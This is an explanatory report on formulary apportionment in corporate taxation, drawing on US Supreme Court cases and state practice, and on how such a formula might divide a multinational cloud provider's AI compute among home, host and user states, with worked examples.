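# Dividing a multinational's AI compute among states by formula, on the model of corporate tax apportionment

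## How a formula divides a company's profit among governments

Formulary apportionment divides one company's total profit among several governments so that each can tax a share. Tax officials start from the profit of the whole business, measure how much of its property, payroll and sales lies in each territory, and split the total in proportion. They do not try to trace where each dollar was earned. US states divide corporate income this way, German municipalities and Chinese provinces use similar formulas, and the European Union has tried since 2011 to agree on one for its members.

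The *base* is the total that governments divide. A *factor* is a measure, such as payroll, and a state's share of it helps set the state's share of the base. The *key* is the set of factors and their weights.

In principle, a formula could divide something other than profit. A company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) may run the business from one country, keep its machines in a second and sell to customers in a third. A government deciding how much of that power to count as its own would face a problem much like the tax collector's. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to divide AI compute by formula, so anything this report says about compute is inferred from tax rules and court cases, which are on record.

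### Why profit has no single location

In 1915 the Underwood Typewriter Company made a profit of $1,336,586. It built all its machines in Connecticut, ran its main office in New York City and sold through branch offices in several states. Whittemore's case summary, *Underwood Typewriter Co. v. Chamberlain*, reports that the company calculated it had earned only about $43,000 of that profit in Connecticut. State law, however, based Connecticut's share of the profit on the share of the company's land, buildings and goods located there, which was 47% by value. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Underwood Typewriter Co v. Chamberlain* (1920) records that the state's tax commissioner therefore attributed $629,669 of the profit to Connecticut and taxed that amount at 2%, or $12,593. Underwood sued for a refund and lost. The Court held that the gap between the two profit figures did not prove that Connecticut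 had taxed income earned elsewhere.

There may be no right number, because Underwood had to both build and sell its typewriters to make any profit. Wiehe (2012), in *Corporate Income Tax Apportionment and the “Single Sales Factor”*, a brief for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, makes the general point that profit depends on both supply and demand, and that nobody can accurately work out which part of a company generates a given dollar of it.

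Separate accounting treats each affiliate of a company as an independent firm, and each government taxes the profit that the local affiliate books. Affiliates trade with one another, so the company has to put a price on every internal sale, loan and service. Under the arm's length standard, that price should be the one that two unrelated firms would have agreed on. The US federal government has applied this standard to multinationals since 1935, according to *Using the Experience in the U.S. States to Evaluate Issues in Implementing* (Weiner 1999), a US Treasury paper on formula apportionment.

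The internal price affects how much profit each state can tax. Suppose a factory spends $60 on a machine and sells it to the company's own sales office in another state, which spends $10 on selling it and receives $100. The company earns $30. If it sets the internal price at $70, the factory books $10 of profit and the sales office $20. If it sets the price at $85, the factory books $25 and the sales office $5. The two states' tax bases change even though the machine, the customer and the total profit stay the same. When unrelated companies trade the same goods, their price can determine the internal price. Often none do, which leaves the company some freedom to choose the price that suits it.

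Affiliates provide some things to each other without ever setting a price. The leading American ruling on this, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Container Corporation of America v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983), concerned a maker of paperboard packaging with 20 foreign subsidiaries. Very few goods moved between them, with the parent supplying about 1% of what the subsidiaries bought. But the parent held or guaranteed roughly half of the subsidiaries' long-term debt, and it advised several of them on manufacturing, engineering and insurance, sometimes without charge. The Court objected that companies can manipulate separate accounting, and that even accounts kept honestly leave out much of what affiliates provide to each other.

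Formulary apportionment avoids internal prices. Officials add the affiliates' results together, so sales from one affiliate to another cancel out. In the invented case above, the base is $30 whatever the internal price. Officials then divide that base among governments using measures that are easier to check.

The packaging company objected that its foreign subsidiaries were more profitable than the parent and paid much lower wages; at one foreign plant, labour cost about 40% of what it cost in California for the same output. With such a wage gap, a formula that counts payroll assigns more profit to the places where wages are high. The Court replied that the figures for the subsidiaries' profits came from separate accounting, the method whose weaknesses had justified the formula. It added that work done in California might have helped to produce the boxes made abroad, even though no account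 showed it.

The reply about profits is somewhat circular, since it is hard to see what a company could use against the formula other than its own accounts. The Court did leave room for a challenge, however. It cited *Hans Rees' Sons v. North Carolina* (1931), in which a formula based only on tangible property had given North Carolina between 66% and 85% of a company's income over several years. Separate accounts gave the state at most 21.7%, even with every doubt resolved in the state's favour, and the Court struck down that use of the formula. In the packaging case the gap was about 14%, which the majority thought well within the error of any method. Both methods, it wrote, are "imperfect proxies" for an ideal that is difficult even to describe. A formula does not find the true location of profit, but it may do no worse than separate accounts, and it leaves companies less room to choose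 prices.

### The formula

For a company with three factors, each state's share of the base is:

**share = (w₁ × state's share of property) + (w₂ × state's share of payroll) + (w₃ × state's share of sales)**

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each factor counts. Dubin points out in *Changes in State Corporate Tax Apportionment Formulas and Tax Bases* that they must add up to one, or the states together will divide either more or less than the whole profit. The states' shares of property add up to 100%, as do their shares of payroll and of sales, so the fraction of the profit that the formula divides is w₁ + w₂ + w₃. If the weights came to 1.1, the states would tax 110% of the profit.

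Apportionment works only if every state uses the same formula. Suppose a company makes everything in one state and sells everything in another. If the producing state counts only property and the selling state counts only sales, each can tax the whole profit, so the company pays tax on 200% of it. If the two states swap formulas, neither can tax any of it. The states had no common rule in the early years of state corporate taxes, and Wiehe notes that some businesses then had more than 100% of their profits subject to tax.

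With equal weights, the formula uses a plain average of the factors. Hawaii's version, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Apportionment of business income; percentage* (1967), multiplies the income by the sum of the property, payroll and sales factors, divided by three.

California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on its budget, treats the formula's three factors as stand-ins: property for physical capital, payroll for labour and sales for the customer market. Using all three gives a share of the profit both to the places where the company produces and to the places where its customers buy. The equal weights have a weaker justification. In *Container*, the U.S. Supreme Court approved the formula but called the weights "essentially arbitrary". It also admitted that the formula leaves out other things that produce income, and that it relies on a rough assumption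 that a dollar of property or payroll earns about the same return everywhere. The argument for that assumption is that investors would otherwise move their money to wherever returns were higher, but the Court acknowledged that they cannot always do so.

A state's share of the profit depends heavily on how the formula weights each factor. The Legislative Analyst's Office gives the example of a corporation with 20% of its property and 20% of its payroll in California, but only 5% of its sales there. Under the three-factor formula, California's share is (20 + 20 + 5) ÷ 3 = 15%. If California counts sales alone, as most US states now do, its share is 5%. If the company made a profit of $1 billion, California would tax $150 million under the first formula and $50 million under the second, even though the company's workers and customers stayed where they were.

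Smithfield, a meat producer, sold far more in California than it made there. According to the advisory firm REA Advisory, the state's sales-only formula attributed 6.65% of the company's income to California, while the company's analyst put California's part in the activities that generated the income at 1.02%. PwC's *California trial court grants alternative apportionment relief from single-sales factor* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Los Angeles trial court proposed to grant Smithfield a refund based on the three-factor formula. The court repeated an older principle that a company earns its income by developing, producing and marketing a product, and not just at the point of delivery. The 1.02% estimate came from the company's side, so it is not a neutral benchmark, but the case shows that a single-factor formula can badly misstate where a company earns its income if it makes its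 product in one place and sells it in another.

### From railroad track to three factors

American officials first used such formulas on railroads, in the nineteenth century. Under an 1872 Illinois law, a state board valued each railroad's track, rolling stock and right to operate as one unit. Each county, city and town then taxed a share of that value proportional to the track within its borders, so a county with 10 of a railroad's 200 miles could tax 5% of the value. Local assessors valued only property with a clear local use, such as tools kept permanently in one place.

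The railroads objected that each stretch of track should count at its local value. In the *State Railroad Tax Cases* (October 1875 term), the U.S. Supreme Court answered that a stretch of track has hardly any value on its own. Permanently losing a few miles in the middle of the line would hurt the rest of the railroad far more than those miles were worth. Each county therefore had an interest in the whole line, and the Court doubted that anyone had devised a better way to value a county's part than by its share of the length.

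Income was harder to divide because it had no obvious equivalent of track length. Wisconsin began taxing corporate income in 1911 with a formula based on property, manufacturing cost and sales. According to Weiner, the state reasoned that separate accounts for Wisconsin alone were not feasible because most manufacturers did only part of their business there. By 1929 sixteen states taxed corporate income, and the factors in their formulas included purchases, accounts receivable and stock in other companies. Only two of the sixteen combined property, payroll and sales.

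The National Tax Association, a professional body for people who work on taxation, had been working on this problem since 1915. It spent several years looking for a theoretically correct formula, then gave up. It concluded that there was "no one right rule of apportionment" and that the only right rule was one the states would agree to share. In 1933 it recommended the formula then most widely used, known as the Massachusetts formula. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court later explained that the state divided a company's net income into thirds and allocated one third by property, one by wages and one by gross receipts.

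The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for states to copy, wrote the Uniform Division of Income for Tax Purposes Act (UDITPA) in 1957. The act defines the formula's factors as well as their weights, because a shared formula does little good if two states count the same warehouse differently. Gandhi (2020), in *The Forgotten Factor, Part II*, notes that the drafters wanted every part of a company's income to be taxable by some state, but did not try to ensure that a state would actually tax it.

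Few states adopted the act at first, according to a paper for the Montana Legislature. By Weiner's counts, 26 of the 38 taxing states used the formula itself in 1963, 41 of 46 in 1977 and 44 of 46 in 1989. Reaching the 1989 figure took more than half a century from the National Tax Association's recommendation, even though the states shared a country and a currency and Congress repeatedly considered bills to impose uniform rules. This is reason to doubt that governments will quickly settle on a key for compute.

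National governments chose separate accounting over a formula. The Fiscal Committee of the League of Nations studied how 35 countries taxed international companies and considered the American states' formulas as a possible model, but rejected them. Companies already kept separate books for each country because tariffs, languages, currencies and accounting systems differed, and the Committee thought governments would find it almost impossible to agree on a formula or even on what counted as total income. The Committee adopted separate accounting in its draft of 1933, the same year the Massachusetts formula was recommended.

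The idea returned in 2019 under its older name, fractional apportionment, in talks led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on taxing digital business. Grinberg (2020) recounts in *Formulating the International Tax Debate* that it became clear most governments would not support a full move to fractional apportionment.

Not all of the Committee's reasons would apply to compute. Officials can count chips without converting currencies or reconciling accounting standards, although payroll and sales figures would still require both. Getting governments to agree on a formula would be just as difficult.

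### The same arithmetic for AI compute

*AI compute* can mean either the processing capacity of the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, or the amount of that capacity used over a period, such as a month. Idle chips count only in the first sense. The example below divides capacity.

A *cloud provider* is a company that owns computers in large buildings called data centres and rents out their use over the internet. The provider, its computers and its customers can each be in a different country, so up to three states may have some claim to the same machine. The *home state* is where the provider runs its business, the *host state* is where the machines are, and the *user state* is where the customers are. One state can be more than one of these.

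A hypothetical cloud provider operates in three states. State A is its home and has half of its machines and a fair number of its customers. State B has a large data centre and little else. Most of the customers are in state C. In the formula, machines take the place of property.

| Factor | Home state A | Host state B | User state C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Payroll | 80% | 2% | 18% |
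| Sales | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| **Share with equal weights** | **53.3%** | **15.7%** | **31.0%** |

A's share is (50 + 80 + 30) ÷ 3, or 53.3%. The same sum gives 15.7% for B and 31.0% for C.

Suppose the company owns 300,000 identical chips, with 150,000 in A, 120,000 in B and 30,000 in C. The key attributes 160,000 of them to A, 47,000 to B and 93,000 to C. Attribution changes only which state's total a chip counts towards, not where the chip is. Compared with a count by location, B's total falls by 73,000, while C's rises by 63,000 and A's by 10,000.

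Most of B's loss comes from the payroll row. In this example the data centre needs few staff, and the well-paid engineers and managers work in A, so B has 40% of the machines but only 2% of the wages. The packaging company's complaint was similar, since a payroll factor favours places with high salaries. C gains because of its customers, although it has only a tenth of the machines.

B also has an argument that Underwood lacked, because anyone with access to a data centre can establish where a chip is, which nobody could do for a typewriter company's profit. A territorial count, which attributes each chip to the state where it is located, would give B its full 40%.

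## What is being divided, and whether compute needs a formula

State B has 40% of the hypothetical company's machines, but the equal-weight formula assigns it 15.7% of the compute. Whether B's government should object depends on how the share is used. In taxation, a larger share generally benefits a state by giving it more profit to tax, although some states accept a smaller share to attract employers. Governments could use compute shares for several purposes, and for some of them a state would be better off with a small share.

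### What the share is for

If governments agreed to limit how much AI compute each state may have, they would need a rule for which chips count towards whose limit. They could also use each state's share of a multinational's compute to divide benefits, such as the proceeds of a levy on cloud providers or reserved time on their machines, or to divide duties and costs, such as the budget of an international inspectorate. Each government would want a large share of the benefits, but a small share of the duties and costs and of the compute counted towards limits.

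These uses are hypothetical, but in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) already list redistributing AI development and deployment across countries among the things policymakers could do with compute. They disagree among themselves about which items on the list would be desirable.

If the agreement limits each state to 100,000 of the 300,000 chips in the earlier example, B exceeds the limit with 120,000 chips under a territorial count but complies with 47,000 under the formula. If the states instead split the cost of an inspectorate's $30 million budget, B pays $12 million under the territorial count and $4.7 million under the formula, while user state C pays $3 million or $9.3 million. B therefore prefers the formula and C the territorial count. If the $30 million is levy income to share out, their preferences reverse.

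The purpose also changes what goes wrong when states use different keys. States that want revenue will tend to choose keys that together claim more than 100% of the base. Under a limit, each state would instead want less compute attributed to it, so a state with many data centres would prefer to count only sales, and one with many customers would prefer to count only machines. This can leave *unattributed compute*, which no state counts as its own. US tax lawyers call the equivalent for profit nowhere income.

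Governments could reduce this problem by using the same figure for several purposes. A state that argued for a larger share of the levy would then also have more chips counted against its own limit and pay more towards inspections. This would give governments some reason not to overstate or understate their shares, although the incentives would not cancel exactly, since a state far below its limit would lose little by claiming more chips.

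### Chips can be counted where they are

The simple case against any formula is that B's chips, unlike Underwood's profit, have a location that officials can check. Sastry and colleagues emphasise this when explaining why governments might regulate AI through compute. Large-scale AI development and use often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, which makes it detectable. They also argue that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. If so, a formula that changes B's count from 120,000 chips to 47,000 replaces a measurement with an estimate.

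The host state also has power over the machines, which payroll and sales figures don't reflect. It can inspect the building, cut off the electricity or take the chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, argue that states that host AI compute are likely to be better placed to impose rules on AI systems than states that don't. American officials evidently worried about seizure. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required approved data centre operators, among other conditions, to have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips.

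Suppose a limit is meant to restrict what a government could do with AI in a crisis. B could take control of all 120,000 chips, and it hardly matters that the company pays its engineers in A. A formula would make B look much less capable than it is.

In practice, the count is harder for outsiders than the argument implies. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the large American cloud providers do not publish exactly how their data centres are distributed across countries. But a government with legal power over the companies could get the figures. The diffusion rule would have required approved operators to report their chips to BIS, facility by facility, every February and August.

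### Owners and users in other states

The case for a formula begins with the fact that states other than the host can have power over the machines. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, explain that under international law a state may regulate both what happens on its territory and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. The United States and China have both passed laws that require their companies to comply with government requests for data wherever the data is stored, so A's government may be able to give orders about a data centre in B. Whether such an order has any effect depends on A's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the two states.

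Customers can also use a chip remotely. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, US controls therefore did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

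BIS partly closed the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold for a significant amount is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, the export rules' measure of chip capacity. Nvidia's H200 chip rates below 21,000 on this scale, according to a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), so reaching the threshold would take more than 570 of them. When it announced the new rule, BIS (2026) said that it was bringing the controls on remote access closer to those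 on physical shipments.

This is good evidence that, for at least one government and one purpose, knowing where the chips are is not enough. It is weaker evidence for a formula, because BIS did not use one and instead looked at who the customers were and how much computing power they received. Other governments could do the same and keep separate counts by location, operator and user without combining them. The case for a formula depends on needing a single figure for each state that gives some weight to all three.

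### How far the counts diverge

If each state's share of the machines were the same whether we counted by host, operator or user, the choice of count would make no difference. The best available evidence on operators comes from Richardson and colleagues, who compiled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. In 2024 they used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, ran ordinary searches where it returned nothing clear, and reviewed the entries by hand. They found projects in 123 countries. They define an operator as a company that runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it.

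Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so Richardson and colleagues used the reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a rough proxy for compute.

| Operator of data centres outside the US | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
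| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value. In 26 countries, they run all the investment that has an American or Chinese operator. For those countries, a count by operator could differ greatly from a count by location.

Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53%. That figure includes Chinese companies' data centres inside China, which should not count as foreign-operated. Counting only Chinese companies' projects in other countries, which make up 1% of the investment, brings the share closer to 49%. The true share could be much higher, since more than a third of the investment has no known operator. American companies operate about 75%, by value, of the investment with a known operator.

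They also estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some jurisdiction over. They start from an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of worldwide capacity is in the United States, and add the American-operated part of the rest:

**0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76**

The United States has 54% of the world's compute by location, and about 76% if compute that American companies operate abroad is included. If the United States claimed 76% and the other host states claimed the 46% on their own soil, the claims would add up to 122%, because about 22% of the world's compute would be counted twice. A formula would prevent this. If American companies ran every data centre in the United States, the US share by operator would also be about 76%. Equal weights on location and operator would then give the United States (54 + 76) ÷ 2, or 65%, and all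 other states would divide the remaining 35%.

These figures are rough. Synergy's estimate covers very large data centres in general, not AI chips specifically. Investment is an imperfect proxy because building costs differ between countries. The search prompt asked about "sovereign compute projects", so the sample may lean towards projects that governments promoted as national ones. Information about China is scarce, and Richardson and colleagues say the 76% could be too high for that reason. Still, the gap between the two counts is too large for moderate errors to close.

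The other main studies count by location. Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of the largest cloud providers' *cloud regions*, the places where a provider offers services from local data centres. They sorted countries into "Compute North", which host chips suited to training AI models; "Compute South", which host chips better suited to running finished models; and "Compute Desert", which host no public cloud AI compute.

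The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed a similar method with researchers from Oxford. The method, described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, records the types of AI chip offered in each cloud region, using the websites and customer interfaces of nine providers that together receive over 70% of global spending on public cloud services. A smaller pilot in 2023 found 187 regions in 39 economies, with 101 of those regions in OECD member countries. Thirteen members hosted chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more hosted chips suitable only for running them. The other members had no public cloud AI compute.

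Neither method could supply the machine shares for an apportionment key. The OECD acknowledges that its method shows which chips are available in a place but not how many, so a region with a few hundred chips looks the same as one with 100,000. The method also leaves out companies' private clusters and government facilities. So far there is a rough estimate of how far location and operator diverge, but no comparable estimate for users, because none of these studies measured where customers are. A country in the "Compute Desert" may rent a great deal of compute from abroad or none.

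### The territorial count inside the formula

A key for compute has a peculiarity that a key for profit does not. Let *p*, *l* and *s* be a state's shares of the company's machines, payroll and sales, and let wL and wS be the weights on payroll and sales. The weight on machines is whatever those two leave, 1 − wL − wS, so the formula from the previous section can be rearranged as:

**share = p + wL(l − p) + wS(s − p)**

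When the base is chips and the property factor also measures chips, *p* is simply the territorial count. The formula starts from the number of chips in the state and adjusts it twice, once for the gap between payroll and machines and once for the gap between sales and machines. With equal weights, the hypothetical company's chips divide as follows (rounding accounts for small discrepancies):

| | Home state A | Host state B | User state C |
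| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Territorial count | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Payroll correction | +10.0 | −12.7 | +2.7 |
| Sales correction | −6.7 | −11.7 | +18.3 |
| **Share** | **53.3%** | **15.7%** | **31.0%** |

B has 2% of the payroll and 40% of the machines. The payroll correction is a third of that gap, so it lowers B's share by 12.7 percentage points, or 38,000 chips. The sales correction lowers it by another 35,000. Each correction sums to zero across the three states, so A and C together gain what B loses.

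This is not a problem in taxation, because there is no correct figure for the formula to depart from. With compute, officials already know how many chips are in state B before they apply the formula, so they need a separate reason for each correction they make to that number.

Measuring some other property, such as land and buildings, would avoid the circularity but replace a direct measure of the base with a worse one. Dividing the compute used in a month instead of the capacity installed would not help much either, since the work still runs on machines in a particular place.

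The payroll correction is presumably meant to measure control, on the theory that the people who decide what the machines do are mostly the well-paid staff in A. Wages measure this poorly. If the company opened a large customer support office in B, B's share would rise even though nobody there had gained any say over the chips. The location of the parent company's headquarters is a more direct indicator, and BIS uses it for customers. The sales correction is presumably meant to measure use. Use may also be measurable more directly, because a cloud provider that bills by the hour should know how many hours of chip time each customer bought.

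So the case for a formula is weakest when the purpose is to limit how much compute a state has. The right measure is the number of chips on the state's territory if the worry is that its government could seize them. If the worry is who can run AI models on the chips, regulators can count use by customer, as BIS now does. Averaging the two counts would address neither concern well, and could let a state comply on paper while having far more chips on its territory than the limit allowed.

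A formula makes the most sense for sharing benefits. Suppose three governments, A, B and C, must divide the proceeds of a levy on the company. A's workers designed and managed the service, B supplied the site and the electricity, and C's customers paid for the service. There is no physical fact about how much of the value each contributed, and the same difficulty led states to use formulas for profit. Duties and costs are an intermediate case. The cost of inspecting buildings depends on where the buildings are, so it would be reasonable to divide it by a territorial count. The cost of dealing with misuse may depend more on who the users are.

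### Two precedents outside taxation

Economists have used a formula to correct statistics on multinationals' profits. When an American multinational books profit in a foreign affiliate, US statistics record it as income from direct investment abroad, even if the work behind it took place in the United States. *Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement* (Guvenen, Mataloni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a parent company that engineers components at home and then transfers the profits from those intangible assets elsewhere. The paper reattributes such income by formula and finds that, on average from 1982 to 2016, 38% of the income officially attributed to US direct investment abroad could be reattributed to the United States. The correction lowers both the measured US trade deficit and the measured return on American investment abroad.

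No government's revenue depended on the result, which is an attraction of starting with statistics. A statistical office could publish compute by location alongside a version adjusted for operators and users, so that governments could see how much the adjustment mattered before attaching any limits or payments to it. The parallel with profit is imperfect. Profit needed correcting because its booked location is often a product of the company's accounting. A company may also choose a data centre's location for tax reasons, but the chips are physically there.

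The AI diffusion rule is closer in subject, since it set percentage limits on where a company could put its AI chips. The limits applied to companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries that obtained a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) summarises them:

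- The company had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and the listed allied and partner countries.
- It could install no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States also had to keep at least 50% there.

Suppose A is the United States, C is a listed ally and B is not on the list. The hypothetical company has 150,000 of its 300,000 chips in A, which exactly meets the 50% requirement. But it has 120,000 in B and could keep only 21,000 there, so it would have to move 99,000, regardless of its payroll and sales.

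The percentages restricted companies, while a separate system of allocations applied to countries. BIS would presume in favour of licence applications until the controlled chips exported to a country passed a set quantity, and would then switch to refusing them. To limit compute in other countries, the US government thus counted chips by destination in both systems and used no formula, though it treated companies differently according to where they had their headquarters.

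The rule did not last long enough to show how companies would have responded. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the agency formally rescinded most of it in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

One part of the drafting is still useful, which is how it defined the total that a percentage limit needs. BIS defined it as the combined processing power of the controlled chips owned by the company and all its parent and subsidiary entities, so a company could not get round the limit by putting its foreign chips in a separate subsidiary. But chips that the group rented from an unrelated company did not count.

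## Which companies and which chips go into the total

A compute key, like the diffusion rule, would have to define whose chips go into the total before anyone could apply the formula. Tax law has a long record of how companies respond to such definitions.

### The unitary group

A *unitary group* is a set of affiliates integrated enough for tax officials to treat them as one business. *A Revenue Analysis of Worldwide Combined Reporting in the States* (Davis, Gardner and Mazerov, 2025) describes the usual test as common ownership plus a shared economic enterprise, and gives the example of an oil company with one subsidiary that extracts oil in Colorado and another that refines it in Montana. Under *combined reporting*, the group adds the two subsidiaries' incomes together and each state taxes a share of the total. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, California combines the affiliates'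 factors as well as their income.

Integration is a matter of degree, so companies dispute it. In *Container* (1983), a packaging company argued that its foreign subsidiaries did not form one business with the parent because they bought little from it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the test is "a flow of value, not a flow of goods", and that the parent's loans, guarantees and advice met it.

By that standard, a cloud provider's data centre affiliates would almost always form one group, because they run the same service and can pass work to one another. An AI developer in which the provider holds a minority stake is harder to classify, because the provider may still supply most of the developer's chips and much of its money. A test based on the flow of value could group the two, but a test based on majority ownership would not.

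### Worldwide or water's edge

States also have to decide whether the group includes foreign affiliates. *Worldwide* combined reporting includes them, and *water's-edge* reporting generally leaves them out. California lets multinationals choose water's-edge reporting, and the Legislative Analyst's Office thinks that for these companies, which affiliates are in the group can matter as much as the formula.

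When states began to use combined reporting widely in the early 1970s, most applied it worldwide. *Container* upheld the method for an American parent with foreign subsidiaries, but left open whether a state could use it on a group with a foreign parent. The Court settled that question in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). Barclays, a British banking group, argued that California's method put an unfair record-keeping burden on foreign companies, exposed them to double taxation and interfered with US foreign policy. The Court rejected all three arguments. On foreign policy, it noted that Congress had known about the states' practice for years and had chosen not to ban it.

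By then the states had mostly abandoned the method. Davis and colleagues recount that multinationals lobbied the Reagan administration for a federal ban, after which the states limited their groups to the water's edge. The British Parliament had also passed a law that would have let Britain retaliate against American companies. Today 28 states and the District of Columbia require water's-edge reporting, and 17 states tax affiliates separately. Alaska still requires worldwide reporting, but only from oil and gas companies. The states moved away from the method despite two victories in the Supreme Court, which suggests that a compute agreement would depend less on legal permission than on whether companies and foreign governments tolerate it.

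Davis and colleagues estimate that if every state with a corporate income tax required worldwide reporting, state revenue from the tax would rise by $18.7 billion a year, or 14%. Florida's would rise by more than 41%. Five states, led by Minnesota, would lose about $400 million in total, because they already tax a good deal of foreign income under other rules. The estimate comes from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, which favours the reform. The gain would be smaller in the first years, while companies used up old losses. The researchers also assume that companies fully comply with the existing rules on foreign income. If companies don't, the states are collecting less now than the researchers assume and would gain more from the change.

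For compute, a water's-edge group would leave out the foreign data centres that make a key necessary. If only some states used it, the states' totals could also fail to match the number of chips the company has. Suppose the hypothetical cloud provider with 300,000 chips has a separate affiliate in each state. With a worldwide group, the equal-weight key attributes every chip exactly once. If only home state A switches to a water's-edge group, it counts the 150,000 chips within its borders instead of 160,000, and the three states' totals come to 290,000, leaving 10,000 chips unattributed. If only host state B switches, it counts all 120,000 chips on its soil instead of 47,000, and the totals come to 373,000, which is 73,000 more than the provider has.

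When a multinational group combines its results for tax, losses in one country cancel profits in another. *Revisiting Formulary Apportionment in the UN Tax Negotiations* (Delpeuch, Laffitte and colleagues, 2026), a note for the EU Tax Observatory, cites estimates that this would shrink the global tax base by around 10%. Compute would avoid this problem. No affiliate can own a negative number of chips, so combining affiliates cannot reduce the total.

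### Size thresholds

Governments usually exempt small companies to save work. How much of the base this leaves out depends on how concentrated the base is in large companies. The same note estimates how much two existing thresholds would have covered in 2019. The lower one is €750 million in revenue, above which groups already have to file a tax report on each country where they operate. The higher one comes from Pillar One, an OECD plan to reallocate some of the profits of the largest and most profitable companies.

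| Multinationals covered | Number | Profit (€ billion) | Share of all multinationals' profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | about 50,000 | 7,054 | 100% |
| Revenue above €750 million | 5,222 to 7,047 | 5,165 to 6,034 | 73% to 86% |
| Revenue above €20 billion and profit margin above 10% | 89 | 809 | 11% |

The lower threshold exempts more than 85% of companies but still covers roughly three quarters or more of the profit. The higher one covers very little of it. The total for all multinationals is the least reliable figure because Delpeuch and colleagues had to scale it up from national accounts, but an error in it would not change the pattern.

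AI compute is probably concentrated in fewer companies than profit is, so a threshold could exempt nearly every company and still miss few chips. The threshold should be based on chips rather than revenue, because a young AI developer can have a large cluster and hardly any customers.

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. If the formula ignored companies with fewer than 10,000 chips, a company with 12,000 could divide them between two affiliates, and neither would be counted. Officials can prevent this by adding up the whole group's chips before applying the threshold. They could also exempt every group's first 10,000 chips, so that a group with 10,001 would have only one counted. But this would give larger companies more reason to split into separate groups, since each group would get its own exemption.

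Pillar One makes a similar allowance by applying only to profit above a 10% margin. This reduces the base for the 89 largest companies from €809 billion to €377 billion. Profit below the margin stays under separate accounting, and Delpeuch and colleagues warn that two governments may then claim the same profit under different rules. Exempting chips would similarly leave it unclear who, if anyone, counts them.

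### Splitting a company

Germany's local business tax lets companies choose which subsidiaries belong to the group. Municipalities tax business profits at rates between 7% and 24.5%, and if a company has establishments in several towns, the towns normally divide the tax base by wages. A subsidiary joins its parent's group for this tax only if the two sign a contract to transfer the subsidiary's profits to the parent. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) concludes in *Nutzung von „Gewerbesteueroasen“ durch Konzerne in Deutschland* (2026) that companies can include or exclude each subsidiary as they like. They can also keep a subsidiary out by making it a partnership.

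The best subsidiaries to exclude make steady profits with few staff, for example by lending money, licensing patents or letting property to the rest of the group. The company moves the subsidiary's manager to an office in a low-tax town, and all the subsidiary's profit is allocated to that town. Germany's largest listed companies have subsidiaries of this kind in such towns. The village of Norderfriedrichskoog charged no business tax until the federal government imposed a minimum rate from 2004, and it attracted many companies with hardly any employees. The village's revenue was then very high for a time but later fell by about 90%, even though no other town had a lower rate, apparently because many of the companies had been there only for the tax.

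A cloud provider could split its compute in much the same way. Suppose the company sells most of its shares in the data centre in B but still buys all of the centre's capacity. The data centre leaves the group, and its 120,000 chips are divided by a separate key. All its machines and staff are in B, and its only customer is the parent in A, so the equal-weight key attributes 80,000 chips to B and 40,000 to A. The group divides its remaining 180,000 chips separately.

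| Chips attributed to | Home state A | Host state B | User state C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One group | 160,000 | 47,000 | 93,000 |
| After the split | 157,000 | 83,000 | 60,000 |

C's total falls by 33,000 chips, though no machine, worker or customer has moved. While the data centre was in the group, its sales to the parent cancelled out and only sales to the final customers counted, most of whom are in C. After the split, the data centre's sales to the parent count as sales in A. If C had a limit of 90,000 chips, the split would bring it under that limit.

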